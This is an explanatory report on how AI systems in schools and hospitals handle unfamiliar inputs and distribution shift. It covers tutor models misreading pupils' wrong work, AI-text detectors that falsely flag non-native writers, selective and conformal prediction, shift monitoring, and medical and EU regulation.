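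A gap in a model's performance between groups does not prove that one group is unfamiliar to it. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025) trained and tested detectors on pupils from the same small American city. Their confusion detector had an AUROC of 0.55 for pupils of one West African nationality and 0.66 for pupils who reported other backgrounds. But the training data included pupils from both groups, and only 18 pupils belonged to the West African group. The researchers treat the difference as a reason for larger tests, not as proof of bias.

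### Tutors and wrong answers

A tutor built on a language model has to recognise what a pupil has done wrong. The mathematics in the training data is mostly correct, so wrong or half-finished work may be less familiar to the model. DrawEduMath, a test by Baral, Lucy and colleagues (2025), lets researchers compare how models perform on correct and wrong work. It contains 2,030 images of pupils' handwritten or hand-drawn answers to maths problems, with questions about each image and reference answers based on teachers' descriptions.

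Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, ran the test on 11 models from 2025. Every model described wrong work less accurately than correct work, even though many of the questions only asked what was on the page, such as how many triangles the pupil had drawn. Among pupils' answers to the same maths problem, the gap was 6 to 10 percentage points.

Pupils who make mistakes might also write less neatly. To test this explanation, the lead author redrew 336 answers with a digital pen, keeping their content and layout.

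| Model | Gap on original images, in points | Gap on redrawn images, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.2 | 7.3 |

Messy images may explain some of the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they can't explain most of it for the other three.

When these four models described pupils' incorrect work wrongly, 29% to 35% of their answers matched what pupils with correct solutions had usually done. In one example, a pupil drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, but the model answered 9, the number in a correct solution. The models seem to base their answers partly on the maths problem instead of the picture.

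Such guessing would lower a model's scores on wrong work even if wrong work were no harder to read. For example, a model might read 80% of drawings correctly, whether the student's work is right or wrong, and guess the usual solution for the rest. If half of those guesses are right for correct work and none are right for wrong work, it will score 90% on correct work and 80% on wrong work. The gap is therefore weak evidence that wrong work is unfamiliar. Wrong work may also be harder for anyone to describe, and the study has no teachers' scores on the same test.

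The models did worst on questions about whether the pupil was right and what had gone wrong. On yes-or-no questions of this kind, some scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some models missed errors while others reported errors in correct work, and even models from the same developer differed in this way, so a tendency to assume that pupils were right does not explain all the poor results.

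Lucy and colleagues also gave the models a teacher's description of each drawing. This helped, but even with the descriptions, the models did worse on these questions than they did on other kinds of question without them. Poor image reading is therefore only part of the problem. A shortage of incorrect work in the training data may also contribute, but measuring its effect would require comparing models that differ only in how much incorrect work they were trained on.

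All the tested models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. A tutor that pupils talk to must also recognise their speech. Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned a speech model on audiobooks, and its error rates were much less predictable on volunteers' recordings. Young children's speech probably differs even more from audiobook narration.

### Model errors and programme benefits

A tutoring programme can help pupils more in one place than in another even if the software is equally accurate in both. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of American studies, reports that tutoring software helped about half as much in studies that included rural schools as in those with only urban and suburban schools. The suggested causes are old computers, slow internet connections and less training for teachers, so the gap may have a different explanation from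 the emotion detectors' similar difficulty with rural pupils.

The same meta-analysis found an average benefit of 0.50 standard deviations for general groups of pupils and 0.28 for lower-achieving ones. This difference alone does not establish whether lower-achieving pupils benefited less because tutors misread incorrect work.

Trials of tutors built on language models have the same limitation. Eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). Access to a tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, as Liu and co-authors report in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026). Neither figure measures how often the tutor was wrong, because results also depend on whether students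 let the tutor do their homework and what help they would have had without it. Researchers have to check what a tutor tells pupils to find out whether it makes more mistakes with unfamiliar ones.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Teachers who suspect that a student used AI to write an essay can run it through a detector. One common clue is low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the text. AI-written text often has low perplexity because language models tend to produce likely words. But people writing in a second language may also use common words and simple phrases, so low perplexity can be a shortcut feature that leads a detector to mistake their writing for AI text.

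Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese education forum and 88 essays by American eighth-grade pupils, all written by people. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays but classified more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), gives the average false-positive rate on the TOEFL essays as 61%. Of those 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

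Those 18 essays show why a second detector's agreement is weak evidence against a student. If the seven detectors had made their mistakes independently, they would have unanimously flagged at most about 3% of the essays, or three of them. They unanimously flagged 20%, so they tended to be wrong about the same students.

The two sets of essays differed in ways besides the writers' first language, including their age and the task. To test whether word choice mattered, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more. Those extra flags could be correct, because ChatGPT had written part of the text. That objection doesn't apply to the TOEFL essays, because the detectors flagged them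 less often after ChatGPT had edited them.

The same weakness makes the detectors easy to evade. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite its own college admission essays in more literary language, detection rates fell from up to 100% to at most 13%.

These results are for detectors from 2023, and newer ones may have much lower false-positive rates. But a detector with a low average rate can still have a high rate for language learners. As with alarms about rare unfamiliar scans, even a moderate rate makes many accusations wrong when most students are honest. If 10 of 100 language learners used AI and a detector catches 9 of them, 14% of its accusations are correct at a false-positive rate of 61%, 50% at a rate of 10%, and roughly 90% at a rate of 1%.

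## Abstaining, monitoring and local testing

Any organisation that uses a neural network for long will give it unfamiliar inputs, and no detector will catch all of them. The organisation can pass doubtful cases to people, watch for changes in the data as a whole, and check whether some of the network's answers are correct.

### Passing cases to people

Selective prediction means letting a model answer some inputs and pass the rest to a person. Suppose a network reads 1,000 chest X-rays and misreads 65. It makes 30 of these errors on the 100 X-rays it is least confident about, 15 on the next 100, 15 on the next 300 and 5 on the remaining 500. Radiologists would misread 10% of the 200 least confident X-rays and 6% of the next 300.

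| Share sent to people | Network's errors | Network's error rate | People's errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65 | 6.5% | 0 | 65 |
| 10% | 35 | 3.9% | 10 | 45 |
| 20% | 20 | 2.5% | 20 | 40 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 38 | 43 |

The network's error rate keeps falling as people read more of the films, but total errors are lowest when people read 20%. On the next 300 films, people would make 18 errors and the network would make 15.

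Abstaining works only if the network is less confident when it is wrong. If a hospital starts to receive children's X-rays and the network misreads them with high confidence, it won't refer them to a person, whatever the threshold. A threshold set on old data can also send more cases to people than planned, as happened with one essay question in Texas.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will include the correct one. The usual version works as follows:

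1. Developers collect n labelled cases that they did not use in training.
2. For each case, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave the correct label.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new case, the system returns every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

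With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th lowest score. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct label. This holds even for a poor network, though its sets will be larger and less useful. A hospital could accept the network's answer when the set has one label and send all other cases to a radiologist.

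The guarantee is an average over all cases, and it fails when the mix of cases changes. Suppose 80% of the labelled films show patients standing up and 20% come from portable machines on the wards. The sets include the correct label for 95% of the standing films and 70% of the portable ones, or 90% overall. At a hospital where 80% of films are portable, the same sets include the correct label 75% of the time.

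Developers can correct for this covariate shift if they can estimate how the mix has changed. They give each portable film a weight of 4 and each standing film a weight of 1/4, then recalculate q. But if the labelled cases include no children, weighting can't make the adult films represent them. Weighting also doesn't help after an exam board revises its rubric, because the old marks are then the wrong labels.

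### Whether people catch the errors

Passing cases to people can work well in tests on past records. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues trained a system to decide when to rely on an AI model and when on a clinician. On British breast-screening records, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. But the researchers used clinicians' past decisions, and people may decide differently when they know a machine has passed them a case.

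In an experiment with wildlife photographs, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) found that people were more accurate when they knew the AI system had deferred to them but did not see its answer.

Seeing a wrong answer can make a person's own judgment much less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Having a radiologist review every mammogram is therefore a weak safeguard when a network gives a wrong answer with high confidence on an unfamiliar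 image.

People can also rely on a system in cases it does not cover. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), its guidance for British hospitals. A hospital's AI tool moves urgent head scans to the top of the radiologist's list, but it is approved only for adults, so it does not prioritise the CT scan of a child with bleeding in the skull. The radiographer who takes the scan notices the abnormality but tells nobody, assuming that the tool will flag it, and the report arrives several hours late.

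The guidance files this case under "misdiagnosis", although the tool made no diagnosis. The hospital's remedy uses the age in the patient's record to send every child's head scan to the top of the list, so it needs no detector of unfamiliar inputs. When a known field identifies the unfamiliar cases, such a rule is more reliable than any score computed from the image.

### Noticing that a whole stream has changed

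A change in the data can be obvious across many inputs even when no single input looks unusual. Suppose a detector for unfamiliar inputs wrongly flags 5% of X-rays of adults and catches only 20% of X-rays of children. A hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a day, all of adults, will see about 50 flags daily. If children start to make up a tenth of the X-rays, the average rises to 65. One such day could be chance, but a week would bring about 455 flags instead of 350, nearly six standard deviations above normal.

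Hospitals can use control charts to spot such changes. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that a control chart plots a summary statistic, such as the number of flags, against limits that mark its normal range. Narrower limits catch changes sooner but cause more false alarms. In simulations reported in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), such a monitor detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays within a day. The same system missed about 15% of the children's X-rays when it judged them one at a time.

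Another approach is a two-sample test, which asks whether two groups of inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. Three types are common:

- **The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test** compares the network's outputs. At every possible cutoff, it calculates the share of old and new outputs that fall below, and it uses the largest difference. Suppose 60% of old films but only 45% of new ones get a pneumonia probability below 0.2, and no other cutoff gives a larger gap. With 500 films in each group, chance would produce a gap of more than about 9 points only 5% of the time, so the test reports a shift. With 100 films in each, the limit is about 19 points, and it reports nothing.
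- **Maximum mean discrepancy** compares features of the images. It adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. To see whether the result could be chance, the test shuffles the images between the groups many times and recalculates it.
- **A classifier-based test** trains a new network to tell old images from new ones. If that network beats guessing on images held out from its training, the groups differ.

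Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared tests of these three types in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, using 130,486 retinal photographs from California. They simulated changes in which all the new photographs came from one subgroup of the old ones, so none of the new photographs was out of distribution on its own. The classifier-based test did best overall. The table shows how often it detected each change after training on 1,000 photographs from each group.

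| All new photographs are | 30 test photographs | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of patients with other conditions, such as glaucoma | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Of the lowest acceptable quality | 29% | 81% | 100% |
| Of one ethnic group | 63% | 84% | 93% |
| Of women | 7% | 8% | 4% |

The test reports a shift 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and it detected a change to all-female patients no more often than that. With 30,000 training photographs, however, it detected this change 79% of the time. By contrast, 150 photographs from each group were enough to detect a switch to images too poor to interpret.

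These figures are for complete changes, and a clinic where the share of poor photographs rose only slightly would need more photographs. The clinic would also have to collect the training photographs before running the test. If it ran the test every week, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean two or three false alarms a year.

### Prevalence shift or covariate shift?

Once a hospital notices a shift, the right repair depends on the cause. If only the prevalence has changed, recalibration can correct the model's probabilities without retraining:

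new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new clinic / odds of disease in the old clinic)

When a model moves from a clinic where 20% of patients are ill to one where 2% are, each patient's odds of being ill are divided by about 12, so a predicted risk of 50% becomes 7.5%. The ranking of patients by risk stays the same. If the images have changed, the network may no longer rank patients correctly, and developers may have to adjust the images or train the network on new ones.

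A rise in prevalence and a drop in a model's specificity can look identical in its outputs. Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity works in general practice, where 2% of patients are ill, and flags 12% of them. It then starts flagging 26%. Prevalence could have risen to 20%, or a new scanner could have lowered the model's specificity to 75%. If the scanner is the cause but the practice recalibrates the model for 20% prevalence, a patient whose predicted risk was 10% will now be given a risk of 58%.

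*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, uses both model outputs and image features to identify the cause of a shift in the data. Output tests were best at detecting changes in prevalence. They detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, and only 25% of scanner changes in an experiment with 250 breast examinations. Most feature tests detected at least 80% of those scanner changes, but on average feature tests detected fewer than half of the prevalence changes.

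The features worked best when they came from a network trained without diagnostic labels. Such a network records more of the details that a diagnostic network can ignore, such as which scanner was used.

With 500 images, the combined method correctly identified prevalence shift 85% of the time and a change of scanner or image source 89% of the time. When prevalence and images changed together, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images. The researchers created all these shifts by resampling public datasets. The method has no category for concept shift, so it could misidentify a real change that included a new definition of the disease.

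One reviewer objected that the paper never tested whether identifying the shift led to a better repair. The objection is fair, and a case in the radiologists' guidance shows that the type of shift doesn't always determine the right repair. After a routine software upgrade to a mammography system, an AI tool's recall rate tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all studies. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, which is a covariate shift. But a new threshold was enough to return the recall rate to normal and keep sensitivity high, probably because the tool still ranked the images well.

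### Why labelled local samples are still needed

A monitor can raise an alarm about a harmless change. In Koch and colleagues' data, a shift toward patients with other conditions was easy to detect, but the network that graded diabetic eye disease caught more of the cases that needed referral among these patients (82%, compared with 58% among patients without other conditions), with slightly more false alarms. A change in the proportion of women and men was the hardest shift to detect, but it would have done little damage because the network caught 66% of the cases that needed referral in both sexes.

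Performance can also fall when the inputs look the same. If a rubric changes, for example, students may write as before and the scoring engine will mark as before, so no test on inputs or outputs can show that the marks are now wrong. The radiologists' guidance describes a hospital that updated a tool for measuring lung nodules on CT scans. When staff ran both versions on the same scans, the versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in size was large enough to change the follow-up. Monitoring the inputs would not have detected this change, because the scans were identical.

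Even with labels, a hospital can miss a model's decline if it tracks only AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models that predicted kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but their probabilities became less accurate as the frequency of injury and its relationship to the predictors changed. *TRIAGE* adds that a stable average can hide a decline in one group of patients.

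The number of labels needed depends on how common the disease is. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 140 patients who have the disease. That means checking about 700 randomly chosen patients if 20% have it, or about 7,000 if 2% do.

Labels can also take a long time to arrive. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* argues that control charts suit breast screening poorly for this reason. Meanwhile, a hospital can track how often the tool and radiologists disagree. The radiologists' guidance gives the example of a rise from 3% to 8% over two audits, which could justify a review. With 100 cases per audit, that rise could easily be due to chance, but with 500 it almost certainly isn't.

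The guidance also describes two ways to audit a tool that detects collapsed lungs. In the simpler one, staff check only the films the tool flagged, which shows how many alarms were correct but not how many cases the tool missed. The fuller audit compares the tool's results with radiologists' reports and has experts examine disagreements. But if the tool and the radiologist both miss a collapsed lung, the audit counts the film as correctly negative, so sensitivity looks better than it is. Running the tool first in shadow mode, with its results hidden from clinicians, at least prevents it from influencing the reports. To find shared errors, experts would also have to reread a random sample of films on which the tool and the radiologist agreed.

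### Guidance and law in medicine

In Britain, the law puts most responsibility for monitoring on manufacturers, who must track how their devices perform after sale. Hospitals have a narrower legal duty. Since October 2024, they have had to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The inventory must list the company, the product, the current version, and the years the hospital installed the product and that version. Staff can use it to connect a sudden change in results with an update, although it won't detect a shift.

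In its professional guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists recommends that hospitals put a named person in charge of monitoring an AI tool, compare its output with biopsies or patients' outcomes where possible, check its results on different scanners, and watch it especially closely after any update. Hospitals should also ask the vendor to confirm in writing which patients the tool is validated for. The college acknowledges that hospitals need money and expertise to follow this guidance.

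In the United States, manufacturers of AI medical devices can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept planned changes when it first reviews the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. A plan could, for example, cover retraining on images from new scanners.

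These are recommendations, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that its guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities. A plan for changing a model also doesn't show whether the current version works on a hospital's patients. The agency's public database of device problems is of limited help. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that the database collects adverse events and has no way to record a covariate shift that has not yet harmed anyone.

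### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including many medical devices and systems that evaluate what students have learned. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions, and the systems must be as resilient as possible to errors or inconsistencies in the environment where they operate. A recital explaining the law's purpose adds "unexpected situations" to that list (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*) and suggests mechanisms, which could include abstaining, that let a system safely interrupt its operation.

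Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical standard and doesn't mention distribution shift. A developer could meet a stated accuracy on its own test data without showing how the system performs elsewhere. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but delays in writing them were a main reason the EU postponed the rules in July 2026.

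Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk duties apply to educational systems from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The duties on medical devices may never take effect in this form. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting them from the Act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to add specific rules later (Petrie-Flom Center, *AI in Medicine*). The European Parliament's health committee has backed the wider reform with some changes (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación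 de los reglamentos de productos*, 2026).

The EU's existing medical device law, described by Koch and colleagues, would still require manufacturers to monitor a device's performance throughout its life and to investigate and correct problems. No comparable law covers essay scorers or dropout models, so the AI Act is the main new protection for schools. Article 26 of the Act will also require schools and other organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor those systems, assign competent people to oversee them and, where they control the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

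Schools have less guidance than hospitals, but they can often test faster. Teachers can mark a random sample of essays within days, while a hospital may wait months to find out whether a patient had cancer. About 320 essays are enough to measure a 70% agreement rate between teachers and the scoring engine to within 5 percentage points. If teachers mark the essays without seeing the engine's scores, and repeat the test whenever the question, rubric or software changes, the school will have direct evidence of how well the engine scores its own students' essays.
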